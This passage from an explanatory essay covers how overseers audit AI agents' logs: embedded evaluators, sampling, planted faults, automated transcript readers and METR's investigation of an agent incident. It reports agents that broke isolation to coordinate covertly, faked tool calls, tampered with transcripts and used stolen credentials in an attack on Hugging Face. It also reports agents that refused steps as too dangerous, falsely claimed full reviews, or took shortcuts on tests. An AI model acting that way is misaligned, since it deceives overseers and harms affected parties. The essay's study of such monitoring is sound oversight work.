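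A company might also withhold a fact simply because it is embarrassing, and outsiders cannot easily tell this motive from the others. Readers can infer from silence that a reporter is withholding something only when they know he has something to disclose, and before 10 September nobody in the Australian government knew there was anything to disclose.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

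This would go well beyond the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set the terms of that review, limited it to roughly the week of the breach, and gave the three investigators only a few days on site. The review excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. Even if everything in the review was accurate, it could give readers too narrow a picture of the problem.

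On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share even the architecture when the need is great enough.

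Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, needs approval before it can publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports on questions such as whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

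Under one of its terms, Apollo may publish what it hears from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring tool was off for a week, and no log shows this. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how that limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. Readers would know that information was missing, but not how serious it was.

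Engineers also have to be willing to talk to outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

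The companies also choose their evaluators. The first one Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory if they have other significant business with it.

Even an independent team with full access can read only a small fraction of what a lab's AI agents produce. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", a security consultant says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. At the billing supervisor's reading speed, six people would read about 1,700 pages in an eight-hour day, little more than half of what her forty agents produced. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform produced as much as a billing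 agent, METR's team could read about one page in 1,300, even if it did nothing else.

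## How can omissions be reduced or found?

Evaluators who can read only one page in 1,300 can still learn a good deal about the rest by choosing pages at random. Beer also wanted managers to be able to look at operations directly rather than through reports, and he made this a permanent part of the Viable System Model.

### Reading raw records directly

Beer called the managers with an overall view of the operations System Three. They receive regular reports, but they can also send somebody to look, through a separate channel he called System Three Star. *Diagnosing the System* (Beer, 1985) describes this channel as "sporadic" and "high-variety" intervention in actual operations, with audit as a typical case.

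At Falcondale, Beer and his listeners used workplace safety to distinguish the channels. Safety laws reach the operations as commands. A shared understanding of safe practice comes from System Two, which stops operations from disrupting one another, as a timetable does in a school. Safety checks go through Three Star.

An auditor examines a small amount of activity in detail, and so can find kinds of fault that the billing supervisor's page, with only a word or two for each of forty runs, has no word for. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which a model scored unexpectedly badly. Researchers read a small number of transcripts and found that the agent had declined important steps, often as "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. The score had made this unwillingness look like inability, and a word search would have missed some of the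 refusals because they contained no obvious keywords.

If a fraction p of all runs contain a fault, a random sample of n runs includes at least one faulty run with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one run in 1,000 is faulty, this probability is 63 per cent for a sample of 1,000 runs and 95 per cent for a sample of 3,000.

The reader also has to recognise the fault. If she does so with probability s, p × s replaces p. Programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39 per cent of silent defects. A reader who recognised faults at that rate would have a 69 per cent chance of finding a fault in 3,000 runs, and would need about 7,700 runs to reach 95 per cent.

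*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar calculation for the standard tests used to compare AI agents. To rule out flaws in 5 per cent or more of the transcripts, people who catch 80 per cent of flaws would need to check about 75 transcripts without finding any, and a program that catches half would need to check about 120 with the same result.

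Audits can therefore find common faults with little reading, but finding rare ones takes much more. A billing agent's daily record averages 75 pages and takes the supervisor about two hours to read, so reading 3,000 of them would take her about three working years. If she read one record a day for 250 working days, her agents would produce about ten faulty runs in that time, and she would have a 22 per cent chance of reading the record of at least one of those runs.

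An overseer can improve her odds of finding faults by choosing runs in which an agent entered an unusual system. She will then find mainly the ones somebody thought to look for, so it makes sense to keep some of the sample random. An audit of the log would still not show where the agent got its password.

### Categories that start from the overseer's decisions

Designers can also make omissions less likely by starting from the actions the overseer can take. For each action, they identify the fact that should prompt it and give that fact a fixed heading in the report.

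| What the supervisor can do | Heading she needs |
|---|---|
| Restore a test | Tests that an agent deleted or changed |
| Revoke a password | Passwords used that nobody issued for the task |
| Withdraw access | Systems entered that the task did not require |
| Send a task back | Requirements that the agent did not check |

A summariser with these headings has to look for each fact.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The people who will use a report define the categories they need, with help from experts on the task. Language models then apply the categories to the transcript. The tool uses the same definitions for every run of the same kind of evaluation and records them so that others can inspect them.

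Pilditch and colleagues' demonstration used an agent that had to research and write a paper on machine learning. A model gave each of the lead agent's 580 outputs one of ten labels for research activities, or "Other". Only two outputs were labelled "hypothesising", and none "analysis design". The agent may have done hardly any of this work, or the labels may have missed it because each output could have only one. For example, an output in which the agent mostly fixed a bug and briefly formed a hypothesis would count as debugging. They conclude that a missing label is weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each category would avoid this loss, but would require more calls to the model.

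Categories also need to fit the task. Mohl and colleagues used programs to look for cases where an agent could get the answer without doing the work. The programs flagged almost every transcript from a hacking benchmark, probably because finding hidden information is part of the exercise. Likewise, opening the customer database would be normal for an agent asked to correct customer records.

The main drawback is that the list takes up the time of people who know the work, who must revise it whenever the overseer gains a new response. The list also leaves out whatever nobody foresaw, and a large "Other" category is a useful warning of this. When Pilditch and colleagues classified why agents had opened each other's files, the reason remained unclear in 558 of the 922 cases.

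### Summaries with links to the evidence

A layered summary lets a reader move from a short account to a longer one and then to the record. In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise books in layers. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. A person could check a statement in a summary against the layer below without reading the book.

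A detail reaches the top layer of summaries only if it looks important early on. If an agent reads a password in an old file and uses it forty passages later in the log, the lowest layer may have left the password out.

Anthropic's Clio, from 2024, summarised conversations between people and Claude in layers. It grouped similar conversations, described each group and arranged the groups in a hierarchy for analysts to explore. To protect privacy, it discarded groups below a minimum size. That minimum suits a study of common uses of Claude, but it would exclude a fault that occurred only once.

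Transect lets a reviewer go from any label in its report to the part of the transcript behind it. Some of its programs use no language model and copy facts from the log, such as when one agent handed work to another. Others use one to classify what the agent was doing. The report puts both on one timeline. In the demonstration, agents generated 13 million tokens, 89 per cent of them in work that the lead agent had delegated.

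How useful a link is depends on the evidence it leads to. The tool labels each delegated job by the lead agent's instructions, which may differ from what the other agent did. In one case, a reviewer could follow links to an agent that had been told to fix nine problems in a draft and had opened the document listing them. The reviewer would still have to check the agent's edits to see whether it fixed any of them.

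Links also require somebody to keep the full record. Beer had not intended to keep it once Cyberstride had filtered its data. Readers still have to browse the timeline or the record to find a fact the summary omits.

### How accurate are automated log readers?

A program that reads logs for the overseer is also a transducer, with its own omissions. Mohl and colleagues measured how large these can be by having two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade transcripts from 0 to 3 for four kinds of flaw. They counted a grade of 2 or 3 as an alarm. The table compares the alarms with human judgements.

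| Flaw in the test | Caught by GPT-5.4 | Caught by Sonnet 4.6 | Caught by at least one | Sound transcripts that at least one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could get the answer without doing the task | 70% | 42% | 75% | 20% |
| Unclear instructions could make right answers fail | 25% | 45% | 61% | 13% |
| The answer was easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 93% | 17% |
| A broken tool held the agent back | 74% | 17% | 78% | 17% |

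The estimates are rough because there were few confirmed flaws. For broken tools, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 42 to 100 per cent. The study also concerned flaws in tests rather than misconduct by agents, although the two can overlap. In one transcript, an agent was asked to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting graph. It ran none of them and read the labels in the code that draws the graph. Its answer would have looked the same if it had run the programs, but a scanner and a human grader caught the shortcut.

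Human judgement is an imperfect standard here. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may have missed flaws too. On the test transcripts, the graders could also see the programs' output, which may have biased their judgements towards it.

False alarms matter most when faults are rare. If the billing company checked 10,000 runs a year, ten of them faulty, a pair of models as accurate as those in the table's top row would catch seven or eight of the ten and raise about 2,000 false alarms. Reading all the flagged runs, at two hours each, would take over 4,000 hours. If each alarm linked to the relevant lines and took five minutes to check, the total would be about 170 hours.

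Checking only the flagged runs cannot reveal what a program missed, so Mohl and colleagues also had people read transcripts of runs that the programs had neither flagged nor rated as suspicious. Suppose a program flags 100 of 10,000 runs, and people confirm that 60 of those are faulty. They then read 300 of the other 9,900 at random and find one fault. Since they read one in 33 of the unflagged runs, this suggests that the program missed about 33 faults and caught roughly 60 out of 93. The sample shows that the program missed some faults, but with only one example, the number missed could be anything from one to about 180.

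### Several summarisers

If one summariser leaves out a fault, another may include it. Suppose three summarisers each omit 40 per cent of important faults. If their omissions are independent, only 6.4 per cent of those faults will be missing from all three summaries (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

Now suppose that all three summarisers omit the same 30 per cent of faults because they have learned to treat them as routine, and that each independently omits one in seven of the rest. Each still omits 40 per cent overall, but about 30 per cent of faults are omitted by all three, so using more summarisers helps little.

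Different summarisers may omit the same details, because language models learn from much of the same text and companies reward them for similar qualities, such as brevity. Summarisers that receive the same prompt have even more in common.

The figures from Mohl and colleagues allow a rough test of whether models from two companies miss the same flaws. If their misses were unrelated, the pair would have detected 83 per cent of the cases where the answer was available without doing the task. They actually detected 75 per cent. For the other flaws, the expected and actual rates were within three percentage points of each other. The models seem to have missed mostly different things, which is encouraging, but the figures leave out any flaw that both models and the human graders missed.

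Running one model several times is a weaker check. In the Transect demonstration, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each output five times and gave the same research label every time for 82 per cent of them. Its labels are therefore fairly repeatable, but they could still be wrong. The agent whose work it labelled was also Claude Opus 4.7, so a habit that caused errors in the work might also have caused errors in the labels.

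Giving summarisers different instructions may help more than adding copies of the same one. One could report progress while another looked for reasons to reject the work, or one could read the agents' commands while another compared the files before and after. A person can then check the points on which they disagree. Comparing summaries won't reveal something they all leave out, so Transect's optional second review includes random spot-checks as well as labels on which the model's answers varied.

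### Planted faults

A company can measure how much its own reports omit by planting a known number of faults, letting the reporting chain run as usual, and counting how many are reported to the overseer. The methods above cannot measure this, because the company does not know how many faults there were to begin with.

The billing company could leave a marked password, which opens nothing of value, in an old file. Suppose agents use such passwords 100 times, the log records 95 of these uses, the summaries mention 60, and the supervisor responds to 45. Of the 55 uses that get no response, the summariser left out 35, more than were lost at any other stage. If the company instead added the logins to the log by hand, it would not learn how often logging fails.

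Natural faults are usually too scarce for this kind of measurement. Mohl and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100 confirmed cases to measure a program's detection rate usefully (to within about 8.5 percentage points if the true rate is 85 per cent). To find that many, people would have to screen about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten had a fault, and about 100,000 if one in 1,000 did.

Mohl and colleagues altered tasks and prompts to create flaws, but they used the results only to develop their programs and measured accuracy on natural transcripts. This was sensible, since an artificial fault may be more obvious than a real one, and a program can learn to recognise how its designers build artificial faults. A detection rate for planted passwords is also weak evidence of how well a program finds faults that nobody thought to plant.

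A supervisor might shut down a useful system because of a planted fault, so somebody must be ready to tell her what was planted. Models may also report a planted fault more faithfully than a real one if they can tell it is part of a test. The company can reduce this second risk by planting varied faults in ordinary work.

### How METR read the Hugging Face records

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what going back to the raw record involves after a serious incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many written as folder names in a store of software packages. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

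Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved.

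Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol read them in three steps.

1. In each of twelve searches, the model went through all the transcripts looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. It listed relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, then wrote a report on them.
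3. The investigators read selected passages of the transcripts and messages, and checked what they could.

This used about $400,000 worth of computing credits (roughly $300 a transcript), which OpenAI provided free. The automated readers reduced an impossible amount of reading to well over a thousand pages of analysis, but the investigators still did not have time to read much of the results of three of the twelve searches.

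An early search for deception missed the faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Later analysis found some, so METR added a search for tampering, which led to the 96 transcripts that Smyth and colleagues cite. Even this search missed faking by the agent that had started the message board.

In another case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis agent that reviewed the case suggested the first might have exaggerated the problem. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had also been GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators.

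To check whether they had the right transcripts, the investigators also took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. With the roughly 285 transcripts available on the second visit, they could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. With the final set, the investigators traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent. This check is similar to planting faults, but the known events come from a second record. It cannot detect an event missing from both records, and METR found that agents had also communicated outside the board.

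### Stating what was left out

Readers can allow for gaps they know about, so a report should describe the limits of the search behind it. The billing supervisor's page might state that the summariser read the agents' commands but not their messages, that alerts cover only logins that opened more than 1,000 customer records, and that 45 of the last 100 planted faults reached her.

A program should compile as much of the statement of gaps as possible by counting, since agents in the study by Smyth and colleagues often claimed to have reviewed everything after skipping files. The statement takes up space, and the supervisor may stop reading it, especially if it is the same every day. It also covers only known gaps.

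METR documents the gaps in its report unusually thoroughly. It gives the dates covered, estimates that just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board appears in the transcripts, and identifies the searches whose results went largely unread. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased other passages and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, which lets readers distinguish them from the agents' own words. Angle brackets mark anything METR was unsure it had understood.

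The report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. As with the redaction notices that California requires, readers learn that something is missing but not what it is. They must trust METR's view of what was important, and METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and called for the access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

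Reporting a gap can also lead someone to fill it. After the second visit, the investigators wrote in their draft that they had probably seen only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI confirmed this and invited them back to study a fuller set of transcripts. On that third visit, they learned that agents had succeeded in faking tool calls. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent that had organised much of the work.
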